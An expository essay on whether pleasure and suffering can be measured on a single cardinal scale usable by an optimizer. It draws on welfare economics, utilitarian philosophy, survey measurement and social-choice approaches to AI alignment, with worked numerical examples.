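# Can happiness and suffering be measured on one scale that an optimizer could use?

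## What an optimizer needs from a happiness scale

Happiness scales are survey questions in which people rate how they feel or how their life is going, usually from 0 to 10. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices use the answers to compare countries, follow trends and judge policies. The OECD (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of its member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys.

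Jeremy Bentham and the other early utilitarians understood utility as pleasure and pain, and judged an action by the balance of the two it produced. Acting on that idea requires a number for how good or bad each outcome is for each person, and it must make sense to add those numbers together. An *optimizer*, a system that picks whichever available option scores highest on a given objective, needs such numbers most. Designers of AI systems already face a version of this problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats an AI system whose decisions affect several people as a problem in social choice, the field that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. The paper derives rules that maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on human preferences about kidney allocation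 and charitable food distribution, among other cases.

### Feelings, judgements and preferences

The word "happiness" covers several things that surveys measure separately. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks four questions, which HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reproduces. Two of them are "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" The other two ask how anxious the person felt yesterday and how far they feel the things they do in life are worthwhile. Answers run from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely".

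The questions about yesterday are *hedonic measures*. They are meant to measure the *valence* of experience, or how pleasant or unpleasant it is, moment by moment or over a short period. The question about life nowadays measures *life satisfaction*, a person's overall judgement of their life. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, an analysis of more than 450,000 answers to a daily US survey, makes the same distinction between the emotional quality of everyday experience and what people think of their life when they consider it.

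How people feel during the day can differ from how they judge their lives. Unemployed people in Britain report much lower life satisfaction than people in work, but time diaries from 2014 and 2015 show that they enjoy their average day more because they spend more of it on leisure. In American data, however, the unemployed report more sadness on an average day. An optimizer maximizing enjoyment as the British diaries record it would have little reason to find these people jobs, while one maximizing life satisfaction might make that a high priority.

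On the hedonic question about happiness, a 0 means "not at all" happy, which could describe boredom or agony. A separate question measures anxiety, and the two answers don't determine how many points of happiness offset one point of anxiety.

Economists usually use "utility" to mean decision utility, which they infer from people's choices. Knutsson (2016), in an essay on measuring happiness and suffering, follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in distinguishing this from experienced utility, which is pleasure and pain. On a preference-based view, a person does well by getting what they want, whether or not it feels good. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, points out that someone could regard preferences as mere rankings and still accept that feelings come in amounts that we can compare between people. Doubts about adding up preferences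 therefore do not automatically apply to feelings.

The most developed unit of account in this area is the *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which the OECD defines as one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends valuing every WELLBY at the same amount of money, within a range whose central value is £13,000. What Works Wellbeing (2020), a British research centre, says that adding WELLBYs together assumes that every person counts equally, and so does every point on the scale.

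### Scales and permitted transformations

Whether it makes sense to add two numbers depends on what they measure. The standard account comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales by which transformations of their values preserve the information those values carry.

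An *ordinal scale* shows which of two states is better, but not by how much. Any change that preserves the order loses no information, such as replacing every score with its square root. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals.

On a *cardinal* or *interval scale*, differences are meaningful as well as order, so a step from 3 to 4 equals a step from 7 to 8. The only rescalings that preserve this information have the form x′ = ax + b, with a greater than zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Equal differences stay equal, but ratios can change. 20°C and 10°C become 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50.

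A *ratio scale* also has a non-arbitrary zero. Only multiplication by a positive constant, x′ = ax, preserves its information. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

These rules determine which calculations make sense. Any change to the scale that preserves order leaves the same person at the median, but only a change of the form ax + b is sure to leave the same person at the mean. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging their values was, strictly, improper. He didn't want to ban the practice, because it often led to useful results, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between values are unequal.

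### Ann and Ben

Suppose an optimizer must choose between two options. Option A gives Ann a score of 2 and Ben a score of 9, while option B gives each of them 5. Ann is three points lower under A than under B, but Ben is four points higher, so the optimizer picks A. If the scores measure life satisfaction and last a year, A is ahead by one WELLBY, worth £13,000 at the Treasury's central value. The table repeats the calculation with some of the numbers changed.

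| Change | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 9 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 | A |
| Square root of every score | √2 + √9 = 4.41 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 | B |
| Ann's unit doubled | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 | B |
| Zero moved from 0 to 5 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | A |
| Zero at 5, suffering counted double | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | B |

**Equal steps.** Taking square roots doesn't change anyone's ranking, so Ann is still better off under B and Ben under A. If the original scores were only ordinal, the square roots contain the same information, and the optimizer has no reason to prefer either set. The square roots could also reflect how people report their feelings. Each person has a *reporting function*, the rule by which they turn an inner state into a number on a survey scale. If feelings follow the square root of the reported score, a point near the top of the scale represents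 a smaller difference in feeling than a point near the bottom. Ben's four-point difference then becomes 0.76, and Ann's three-point difference becomes 0.82.

Survey evidence is needed to determine how far real answers depart from equal steps. Plant argues that this is a matter of degree, and that the departure matters if it is large enough to change a conclusion. In this example, it is just large enough. If option A had given Ben 10 instead of 9, it would still have scored higher after taking square roots, by 4.58 to 4.47.

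Some decisions don't need equal steps. An option that gave Ann 5 and Ben 9 would be better than both A and B judging only by the order of the scores, because compared with either option, it leaves one person better off and neither worse off. Equal steps are necessary when one person has to lose for another to gain, or when someone has to go through a bad year now to have a better one later.

An optimizer needs a unit that is the same size for everyone. Doubling Ann's scores keeps her steps equal to one another and changes only their size relative to Ben's. Plant compares subjective scales to measuring sticks, which may be crooked or differ in length. In the example, B overtakes A once one of Ann's points is worth more than one and a third of Ben's.

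For a fixed group of people, a sum requires only equal steps and a common unit. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) expresses this as a permitted transformation in which each person's utility u may become a + bu, where b must be the same for everyone but a may differ. Adding 100 to all of Ann's scores, for example, would still leave A ahead, by 111 to 110. The optimizer has to compare her gains and losses with Ben's, but it doesn't need to know which of them is happier.

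In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a common unit for preferences. The unit must be something outside each person, such as a quantity of some good, of which t extra units raise everyone's utility by exactly t. When several such units exist, they generally lead to different rankings of social outcomes, and choosing one requires further economic or moral considerations. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the resulting numbers reflect what anyone feels, so their method does not supply the missing unit for a hedonic scale.

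An optimizer needs **a fixed zero** if its choices can change how many people exist. When the same two people exist under both options, moving the zero from 0 to 5 takes ten points off each total and leaves A ahead by one, so a plain sum still favors A. But adding a third person at level 3 raises the total by 3 if the zero is at 0, and lowers it by 2 if the zero is at 5.

The relevant zero here is the *neutral point*, the level at which living on is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. Researchers disagree about where it falls on a 0 to 10 scale. The neutral point matters for any decision that changes how many people live or how long, including a choice between a treatment that saves lives and one that improves them. Even if researchers agreed on it, someone would still have to decide how good a new life must be to count as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues call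 this threshold the critical level, α, and study a rule that adds up u − α across everyone alive, where u is a person's wellbeing. They recommend setting α above neutrality, because otherwise a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would rank above a smaller one of excellent lives.

In the last row of the table, suffering counts double. To apply that weight, the optimizer needs a *zero point*, the level at which a state is neither good nor bad, to identify which scores represent suffering. It also needs an *exchange rate*, the amount of happiness taken to balance a given amount of suffering.

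The zero point and the weight on suffering interact. With the zero at 2 or lower, nobody suffers under either option, so the double weight has no effect. With the zero at 3, the options tie at 4 points each. With the zero at 4, B wins with 2 points to A's 1. The zero can therefore decide between the two options once suffering has its own weight, although it made no difference to the choice when Ann's and Ben's scores were simply added. The plain sum also has an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, of one point for one point.

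Knutsson concludes that any claim about whether happiness outweighs suffering across a mixed group needs a single ratio scale that covers both feelings and all the people. He doubts that such a scale exists. It would have to support claims such as "Ann's suffering is twice as great as Ben's happiness", much as a scale for weight supports the claim that Ann weighs twice as much as a child.

### The adviser and the maximizer

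A human adviser can leave some of this unsettled. Officials using HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising public spending, should estimate the social value of each option, including the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. Yet according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the department does not allocate money simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. An adviser on Ann and Ben could report that A has the higher total, that B is much better for Ann, and that the choice depends heavily on how bad a 2 is, which someone could then ask Ann.

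Derek Parfit, in a passage Knutsson quotes, held that we can often correctly believe that some pleasure is greater than some pain, although the relative value of such experiences is "very imprecise". Such a belief may be enough for a person deciding whether a cold climb is worth the view.

An optimizer that must act in every case also needs a complete ranking of outcomes, meaning that of any two, one is at least as good as the other. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the automated allocation of resources such as electricity and water, sets this requirement. It also asks designers to state which comparisons between people they can justify before choosing an objective. Adding up scores is appropriate if gains and losses share a unit. A designer who can tell only who is worse off has to use a different rule, usually one that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off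 person fares, and that rule would choose B. A designer who adds up the scores without considering which comparisons are justified still assumes a shared unit and an exchange rate.

Random error in the scores matters less than a wrong unit. Hall and colleagues note that noise near a tie can make the decision switch back and forth, but under a continuous objective the options are almost equally good, so switching loses little welfare. A wrong unit for Ann biases every decision that affects her, always in the same direction.

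Strong optimization can also turn a narrow lead into a near-certain choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train language models on human feedback by compressing people's judgements into a single reward r, then shifting the model towards high-reward responses. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose A and B were two responses, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 11 and 10. The trained model would produce A about 2.7 times as often as B at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 5. The lead is one point in both cases, and doubling Ann's unit would still reverse it.

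## The case that pleasure and pain form one measurable quantity

The classical utilitarians thought that pleasure and pain form a single quantity, like length, and that the hard part is measuring it. If they were right, there is a fact about how large Ann's feelings are compared with Ben's, so doubling her unit is not arbitrary.

### From Bentham to Edgeworth

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) says that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act must also ask whether the feeling is likely to be followed by more of the same kind (its fecundity) and unlikely to be followed by the opposite kind (its purity). If the act affects several people, their number counts too. Of these factors, only intensity and duration describe the experience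 itself.

Bentham proposed judging an act by adding up the pleasures and subtracting the pains it brings each person affected, then summing the results across everyone. He didn't expect people to do this strictly before every moral judgement, but he thought their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to this procedure. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) argues that for him, giving up calculation meant giving up rationality. He counted a pleasure and a pain as equal if a person would have no preference between having both and having neither.

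Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that to seek the greatest total of happiness, we must assume that pleasures and pains stand in definite ratios to one another. He allowed that some pleasures might outweigh any amount of others, in which case we could leave the lesser ones out of the calculation, but he thought that people assume finite ratios throughout in ordinary prudent reasoning. A longer duration can then make up for a lower intensity, so if one pleasure is three times as intense as another, the weaker one will match it by lasting three times as long.

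A scale of this kind needs a zero point, which Sidgwick called the hedonistic zero, a perfectly neutral feeling. The need for it is clearer when we subtract pains from pleasures, because pain then counts as a negative quantity and there must be a point where one changes into the other. People pass between pleasure and pain all the time, and unless every such change is abrupt, they must feel exactly neutral for at least a moment.

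Most of this argument starts from the aim of greatest happiness and works out what that aim presupposes, so a sceptic can accept every step and conclude that the aim makes no sense. The remark about passing from pain to pleasure appeals to experience instead, and it is decent evidence for a zero point. It doesn't give an exchange rate between the two, because a person can notice when an ache gives way to comfort without knowing how much comfort would make up for the ache.

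In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth measured pleasure in *just-perceivable increments*, the smallest increases a person can notice. He took this unit from the psychophysics of Gustav Fechner, who studied how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Edgeworth proposed that all such increments of pleasure are equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it. Total happiness is then the triple integral ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, which adds up increments of pleasure (p) over time (t) and people (n). One person's hour at 30 increments above zero counts the same as three hours at 10 increments, or as one hour at 10 increments for each of three people.

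Edgeworth was more careful than his notation suggests. He admitted that calling one degree of pleasure a multiple of another was "open to question", and relied instead on the practical claim that we should seek both sides of a trade between such pleasures equally. He accepted that the greatest happiness requires giving more resources to people with a greater capacity for pleasure, and more work to those who tire less easily, until they are more tired than everyone else. He expected equal shares among unequal people only in a famine. Edgeworth believed that the capacity for pleasure rises with a being's place in the "scale of evolution" and that better examinations might one day measure it more precisely. A maximizer using his unit would therefore take resources away from anyone it wrongly rated as less sensitive.

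### A unit that two people could share

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned Edgeworth's increment into a survey method. Someone who prefers two spoons of sugar in their coffee to one and a half may be unable to tell two spoons from 1.99, so the smallest difference they can taste is somewhere between 0.01 and half a spoon. *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) describes Ng's method, which assumes that these smallest differences are worth the same for everyone and counts them as steps. If Ann's evening is 12 steps above neutral and Ben's is 6 below, their total is plus 6. Counting steps is laborious, so Ng suggests doing it with small representative samples and using the results to calibrate ordinary happiness questions in large surveys.

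Edgeworth regarded the equality of just-perceivable increments as an unprovable first principle. Ng derives it from the premise that if nobody prefers option y to x, and at least half the people prefer x, then x is better. Suppose a change gives Ann one just-perceivable step and costs Ben slightly less than one of his. Ann prefers the change and Ben can't tell the difference, so the change is an improvement. This is true of any loss smaller than Ben's step, so Ann's step must be worth at least as much as his. Swapping their roles shows that Ben's step is worth at least as much as Ann's, so the two steps are equal.

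The logic is sound, but the premise is based only on what people notice. Suppose Ben's smallest noticeable step in feeling is ten times as large as Ann's. After a hundred exchanges, Ben may have sunk from delight to misery while Ann has gained only about a tenth of what he lost, yet the premise supports every exchange. A defender can reply that feelings have no size apart from the steps people can notice, so calling Ben's step "ten times as large" is meaningless. This reply preserves the unit, but it makes the steps equal by definition.

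The smallest noticeable steps in feeling may not be equal even within one person. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) point out in *Back to Bentham?* that the intensity people report in psychophysical experiments is often a power function of the physical stimulus. In the simplest case, reported intensity is proportional to the stimulus. If a person then notices a change only when it reaches 10% of the current level, each step multiplies intensity by 1.1, and the eleventh step is about 2.6 times as large as the first. Counting the steps as equal would make intense feelings look milder than they are. This objection assumes that the reports of intensity are accurate, though, and someone who trusts the step count more could say that the reports are distorted.

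Ng also thinks that some comparisons between people are beyond reasonable doubt. Being thrown into boiling water is thousands of times worse for one person than an ant bite is for another, because pain evolved to track threats to survival. That seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that such comparisons are impossible. But the choice between options A and B depended on whether one of Ann's points was worth more than one and a third of Ben's, and an example this extreme doesn't help answer that.

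### Measuring pleasure by time

Edgeworth also imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's total happiness over that period. Kahneman and colleagues work out what must be true for this area to be a valid measure of happiness.

They start from *instant utility*, how good or bad a moment feels as the person reports or a researcher records it. A utility profile gives the instant utility at each moment of an experience, and its *total utility* is how good the whole experience is. They then impose three conditions:

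- Adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one makes the whole experience better, whatever comes before or after.

Suppose the ranking of profiles is complete and doesn't jump suddenly when instant utility changes slightly. Then these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks experiences by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is the rating at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero.

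The ratings in this formula only need to be in the right order, with the neutral state marked. The steps between ratings can be any size, because v corrects for unevenness, and comparisons of duration determine v.

Suppose Ann rates a warm bath 2 points above neutral and a favourite song 3 points above. She judges two minutes of the bath to be exactly as good as one minute of the song. Then 2 × v(2) = 1 × v(3), so the song is worth twice as much per minute, although its rating is only one and a half times as high. She also rates laughing with friends at 7, and judges one minute of it to be as good as three minutes of the bath. If one minute of the bath is worth 1, a minute of the song is worth 2 and a minute of laughing is worth 3. Two minutes of laughing should therefore be as good as three minutes of the song, since both are worth 6. If Ann disagrees, her judgements don't fit the formula.

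The values are therefore on a ratio scale, so if the bath were assigned 100 instead of 1, the song would still be worth twice as much as the bath.

All of this assumes that a second minute at the same intensity adds as much value as the first. Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of time. Two minutes of the bath are then worth 1.41 times as much as one minute, so the song is 1.41 times as good as the bath. Laughing is 1.73 times as good as the bath, and two minutes of it still match three minutes of the song. Ann's judgements fit both rules equally well, and it makes no difference which is right as long as she is only choosing among her own experiences. It matters once an optimizer adds her total to Ben's, because four minutes of the bath are worth four times as much as one minute under the first rule and twice as much as one minute under the second. To get totals that can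 be added, Kahneman and colleagues need a further axiom, that the total utility of two stretches joined together is the sum of their separate totals.

Defenders of adding up instant utility over time have a good answer to the most common complaint, that people get bored. If the second minute of a bath is duller than the first, the profile already includes the drop in instant utility. Similarly, a strenuous walk may be less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, and the ratings include that difference too. This doesn't answer the view that an hour of unbroken agony is worse than sixty separate minutes of equal agony. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both in treating stretches of time as separable and in ignoring when they occur. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, doubts that any real episode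 would have the same effect on the total of every life it was added to, since people look forward to events and remember them afterwards, and he can't think of an example of one that would.

*Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) compares the method with the standard theory of decision utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern built on gambles. An hour spent two-thirds at one intensity and one-third at another resembles a gamble with those probabilities. Among episodes of a fixed length, this comparison yields only an interval scale. When length can vary, the scale also has a zero, because an episode that lasts no time has no value. A feeling is then neutral if it can last any length of time without making an episode better or worse. This is an attractive way to find zero because nobody has to decide what "neither happy nor unhappy" means on a questionnaire.

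Each person's unit, however, is arbitrary, and doubling Ann's reversed the choice between A and B. Measurement by duration gives each person a scale with a true zero, but doesn't show whether two people's scales use the same unit. Skyrms and Narens therefore multiply people's values instead of adding them.

Ng's increments might fill the gap, and the two methods can check each other. If durations show that the song is twice as good as the bath, the song should also be twice as many just-perceivable steps above neutral. If it isn't, at least one method is wrong about Ann, whether or not she can be compared with Ben.

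### Pain offset by pleasure

In principle, the duration method also covers pain. Suppose Ann would just as soon have both one minute of toothache and four minutes of her song as have neither. The song is worth 2 a minute, so the minute of toothache is worth −8, and eight minutes of the bath should also offset it. This method combines Bentham's test with Sidgwick's zero, and the exchange rate it gives between pleasure and pain is as precise as Ann's judgement.

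Kahneman and colleagues conclude that an experience with ten minutes of pleasure and an hour of pain is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than six times as intense as the pain. They suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction remember how intense the pleasure was but forget how briefly it lasted.

Their own experiments show how easily people ignore duration when they judge a past experience. Patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but duration had almost no correlation with the later ratings (0.03). The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments correlated with those ratings at 0.67. In another experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate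 trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more.

Memories are therefore a poor source for the trades the method needs. People do better when they see the two experiences side by side. In unpublished experiments of the same kind, they almost always chose the one with less pain. That is encouraging for comparing one pain with another, but none of the experiments combined pleasant and unpleasant moments, so they leave open whether people can trade pain against pleasure consistently.

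Such a trade might also measure something other than how strongly people feel. Suppose Ben has a toothache exactly like Ann's and enjoys the song exactly as much, but wants forty minutes of it in return for one minute of toothache. The method would record his pain, relative to his pleasure, as ten times as strong as Ann's, when he may only think that pain matters more. Bentham assumed that the trades people would accept match what they feel, but Kahneman and colleagues reject that assumption when they separate experienced utility from choice.

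Lacking a common unit is a bigger problem for a group when some of its members are in pain. Skyrms and Narens describe a case with two options. Under the first, Eve has a pleasure of 2 and Adam a pain of 1. Under the second, Eve has a pleasure of 1 and Adam feels neither. Subtracting pain from pleasure gives a tie, but if Adam's unit is made ten times larger, the second option wins by 1 to −8. Even multiplying doesn't work here, and they conclude that they see no sensible way to combine a group's pleasure with its pain.

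### One dimension, many feelings

All these methods assume that there is one thing to measure. The *heterogeneity objection* is that pleasures feel too different from one another for this to be true. The philosopher Fred Feldman gives the example of the warm drowsiness of lying on a beach and the cold shock of a beer on a hot day, which feel nothing alike. If pleasures have no feeling in common, it's hard to see what one pleasure could have more of than another.

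Some philosophers answer that pleasant experiences have in common that we want them to continue. Wants vary in strength, so this view would put all pleasures on one scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen (2012) argues that the view reverses the order of explanation. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good, and if tasting good just meant being wanted, that would explain nothing. A surprise can also be pleasant before a person has had time to want anything.

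Moen also rejects the view, which he finds in Bentham, that every experience comes with a separate sensation of pleasure or pain. Someone who jams a finger feels a single sensation, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there together with a general drop in mood.

His own view, *dimensionalism*, treats pleasantness as a dimension along which experiences vary, with pain below zero. He borrows an analogy with loudness from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and birdsong are very different sounds, but one can be louder than another, and loudness isn't an extra sound that accompanies them. The view also explains how coffee can taste bad to most children and good to many adults. The taste can stay much the same while its pleasantness changes.

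I find no better reply to the heterogeneity objection among the three, but it proves less than a maximizer needs.

Moen reasons that we can compare things on a dimension because they have more or less of it. Minerals also have more or less hardness, but hardness was Stevens's example of an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distances between them. If pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension, durations or just-perceivable steps could measure it, but not necessarily in equal units.

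Pain makes the analogy with loudness less exact, because pain lies below neutral but no sound is quieter than silence. Kahneman and colleagues prefer a comparison with temperature. They think that a scale from extreme distress to extreme pleasure consists of two scales, like those for feeling hot and feeling cold, which meet at a distinctive neutral experience. If they are right, the shared zero doesn't determine the size of a unit of pleasure relative to a unit of pain, and only trades between pleasure and pain can determine it.

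One of Moen's examples raises a further difficulty, though he doesn't intend it to. He invites the reader to eat a chocolate bar while pinching a finger, and reports feeling pleasure and pain at once, in different parts of his experience. That counts against an inner gauge with a single reading. But a utility profile has a single number for each moment, so it requires a rule for combining the pleasure of the chocolate with the pain of the pinch. Bentham assumed that they add. Summing utility over time doesn't test that assumption, because the two feelings occur at the same time. Read has a similar worry about the colonoscopy patients, who may have felt fear, hope or even curiosity that a pain rating left out.

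### Why respondents might share a scale

Even if feelings form one quantity, a survey can measure it only if people turn it into numbers in a similar way. Plant argues that they have good reason to. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that conversation is cooperative, in that speakers try to be clear and rely on listeners to take them in the obvious sense. A respondent who wants a 6 to be understood should therefore use it as other people do. Respondents can't consult one another, so they need a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out without any agreement. Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon.

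Plant thinks two choices stand out in the same way on a happiness scale. One is to make the steps equal, as they are on familiar scales for height and weight. The other is to set the ends at the realistic limits of happiness. If a 10 meant an ordinary good day, there would be no number left for a better one. If it meant the greatest happiness logically possible, losing a job might change someone's score by only 0.000002.

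Ng has suggested that people solve this last problem by stretching the ends of the scale, so that a step near 0 or 10 covers a larger change in feeling than a step in the middle. Plant replies that nobody else could guess how much stretching a respondent had in mind, just as the stranger in New York couldn't guess that you would be waiting at your favourite deli. Respondents don't have to agree exactly on where the limits lie, because random differences cancel out in a large sample.

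This explains how a shared scale could arise without anyone teaching it, but as Plant says, showing that a reading is rational doesn't show that people adopt it. Researchers have to test that, for instance by comparing people's ratings of their own height with their measured height. The argument for equal steps looks stronger than the argument for shared limits. A respondent may have only a vague idea of the best and worst that other people feel, and use the best and worst of their own life instead. Plant's 2020 paper treats this possibility as the main rival to his own view. If Ann and Ben both rate their feelings this way, and Ann's have ranged half as widely as Ben's, each of her points covers half as much feeling as one of his, even though both use equal steps.

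Something similar happens with height. The average Dutchman is about three and a half inches taller than the average Albanian, so "very tall" probably means different things in the two countries. Plant expects what people mean by "very happy" to vary less, because people everywhere share the same biology and see others fall in love or lose someone close to them. That is plausible for broad national averages, but less reassuring for a person who has never known severe pain and has to guess what a 0 is like.

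Plant doesn't claim that the result would be a ratio scale. If Ann and Ben both follow his rule exactly, their scores show how far Ben's 9 lies above Ann's 2, but not whether a 2 is misery or mild contentment.

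## The case that comparisons between people are chosen, not measured

Bentham himself had doubts about adding up different people's happiness. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes him as writing that one man's happiness "will never be another man's happiness", and that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears. In the 1930s many economists came to agree with him. They held that weighing one person's gain against another's loss is a value judgement rather than a measurement.

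### Robbins's challenge

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't fall. Robbins accepted that each person values an extra pound less as their own income rises, but denied that we can infer anything from this about how much a pound matters to someone else.

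He contrasted two disagreements between economists. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because each may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would measure only their blood, and A can't look into B's mind to compare.

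Robbins knew that people make such comparisons all the time, but he thought they were following conventions. Western democracies, for example, assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Suppose a visitor from another civilisation claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful and point to the strife it causes, but couldn't show that it was false.

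Many economists responded by using only preference rankings, a change that Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls the "ordinalist revolution". Rankings are enough to derive the demand for a product, or to recommend a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. But most policies harm somebody. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for these cases. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Moving from option B to option A would pass if Ben would pay more for his four extra points than Ann would need to make up for losing three.

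Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, describes how the compensation test failed. Tibor Scitovsky showed that a policy and its reversal can both pass. Ian Little pointed out that recommending whatever passes is a value judgement. After all, Ann may receive no compensation, and the result depends on how much money Ben has.

### Evidence about other minds

The economist A. C. Pigou, whose work on welfare was one of Robbins's main targets, defended everyday comparisons between people. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he inferred that because people are much alike in the features we can test, they are probably much alike in those we can't. He admitted that this is not proof, but added that nobody can prove that other people exist either, and he put the burden of proof on the sceptic.

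Pigou applied this reasoning to groups. He held that, without a special reason to think otherwise, we may presume that the same goods bring similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, though not to any two individuals. That may be enough to design a tax system, but it doesn't help an optimizer choose between Ann and Ben. Pigou's comparisons also have no zero point. He thought it impossible, even in principle, to say whether total welfare would rise if there were more people with less satisfaction each.

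Evolution supports Ng's comparison of boiling water with an ant bite, and it also counts against the visitor's claim about his caste. All humans inherit the same kind of nervous system, so a tenfold difference in feeling between two castes would be as surprising as a tenfold difference in the size of their hearts.

Natural selection is weaker evidence for a common unit, though, because it acts on what animals do, and what Ann does depends on how her feelings compare with one another. If all her pleasures and pains were twice as strong, the balance between them would be the same, and she could make the same choices. Selection can therefore explain why a burn hurts her more than a bite, but it does little to make her unit match Ben's. The evidence for a common unit comes mostly from shared anatomy, which varies somewhat from person to person.

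Some of Robbins's early critics thought he had set the standard of proof too high. Scarantino reports that Lindley Fraser saw similar uncertainty in all social relations, and that Terence Hutchison proposed comparing people's satisfaction through their reactions to the same stimuli. Such a test, like any attempt to calibrate survey answers, works only if similar feelings produce similar reactions. Robbins was right that no observation settles whether they do. But evidence can make a claim unlikely without refuting it, and what we know about human bodies makes the visitor's claim very unlikely, though it doesn't tell us whether Ann's unit is 1.2 or 1.5 times as large as Ben's.

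### Utility from gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person's choices can yield more than a ranking if they include choices between gambles. Suppose Ann ranks four ways of spending a Saturday, from best to worst: out with friends, at home, at work, and in bed with a migraine. We can give the day with friends a utility of 1 and the migraine 0, and then look for the gamble between those two that she likes exactly as much as a day at home. If that gamble offers an 80% chance of the day with friends, the day at home has a utility of 0.8. If the matching gamble for a day at work offers a 60% chance, the day at work has a utility of 0.6.

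Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ann stays at home or goes to work. She is indifferent between each of these days and its matching gamble, so the coin toss is as good for her as a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of the day with friends, and its utility is 0.7. The same reasoning applies to every gamble, so she prefers whichever gamble has the higher *expected utility*, which we find by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

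This works only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list:

- **Completeness:** she can rank any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z.
- **Independence:** if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both doesn't change her preference.
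- **Continuity:** if she prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is better than y and some other is worse. Someone who would accept no risk of torture, however small, for any ordinary benefit violates this axiom.

The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. If we call the migraine 20 and the day with friends 120, the day at home becomes 100 and the day at work 80, and the ranking of gambles stays the same. Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, always preserves the ranking, so this is an interval scale, like Celsius. The migraine's 0 doesn't mean that it feels neutral. Ben's utilities have their own zero and unit, and nothing in either person's choices connects his unit to Ann's.

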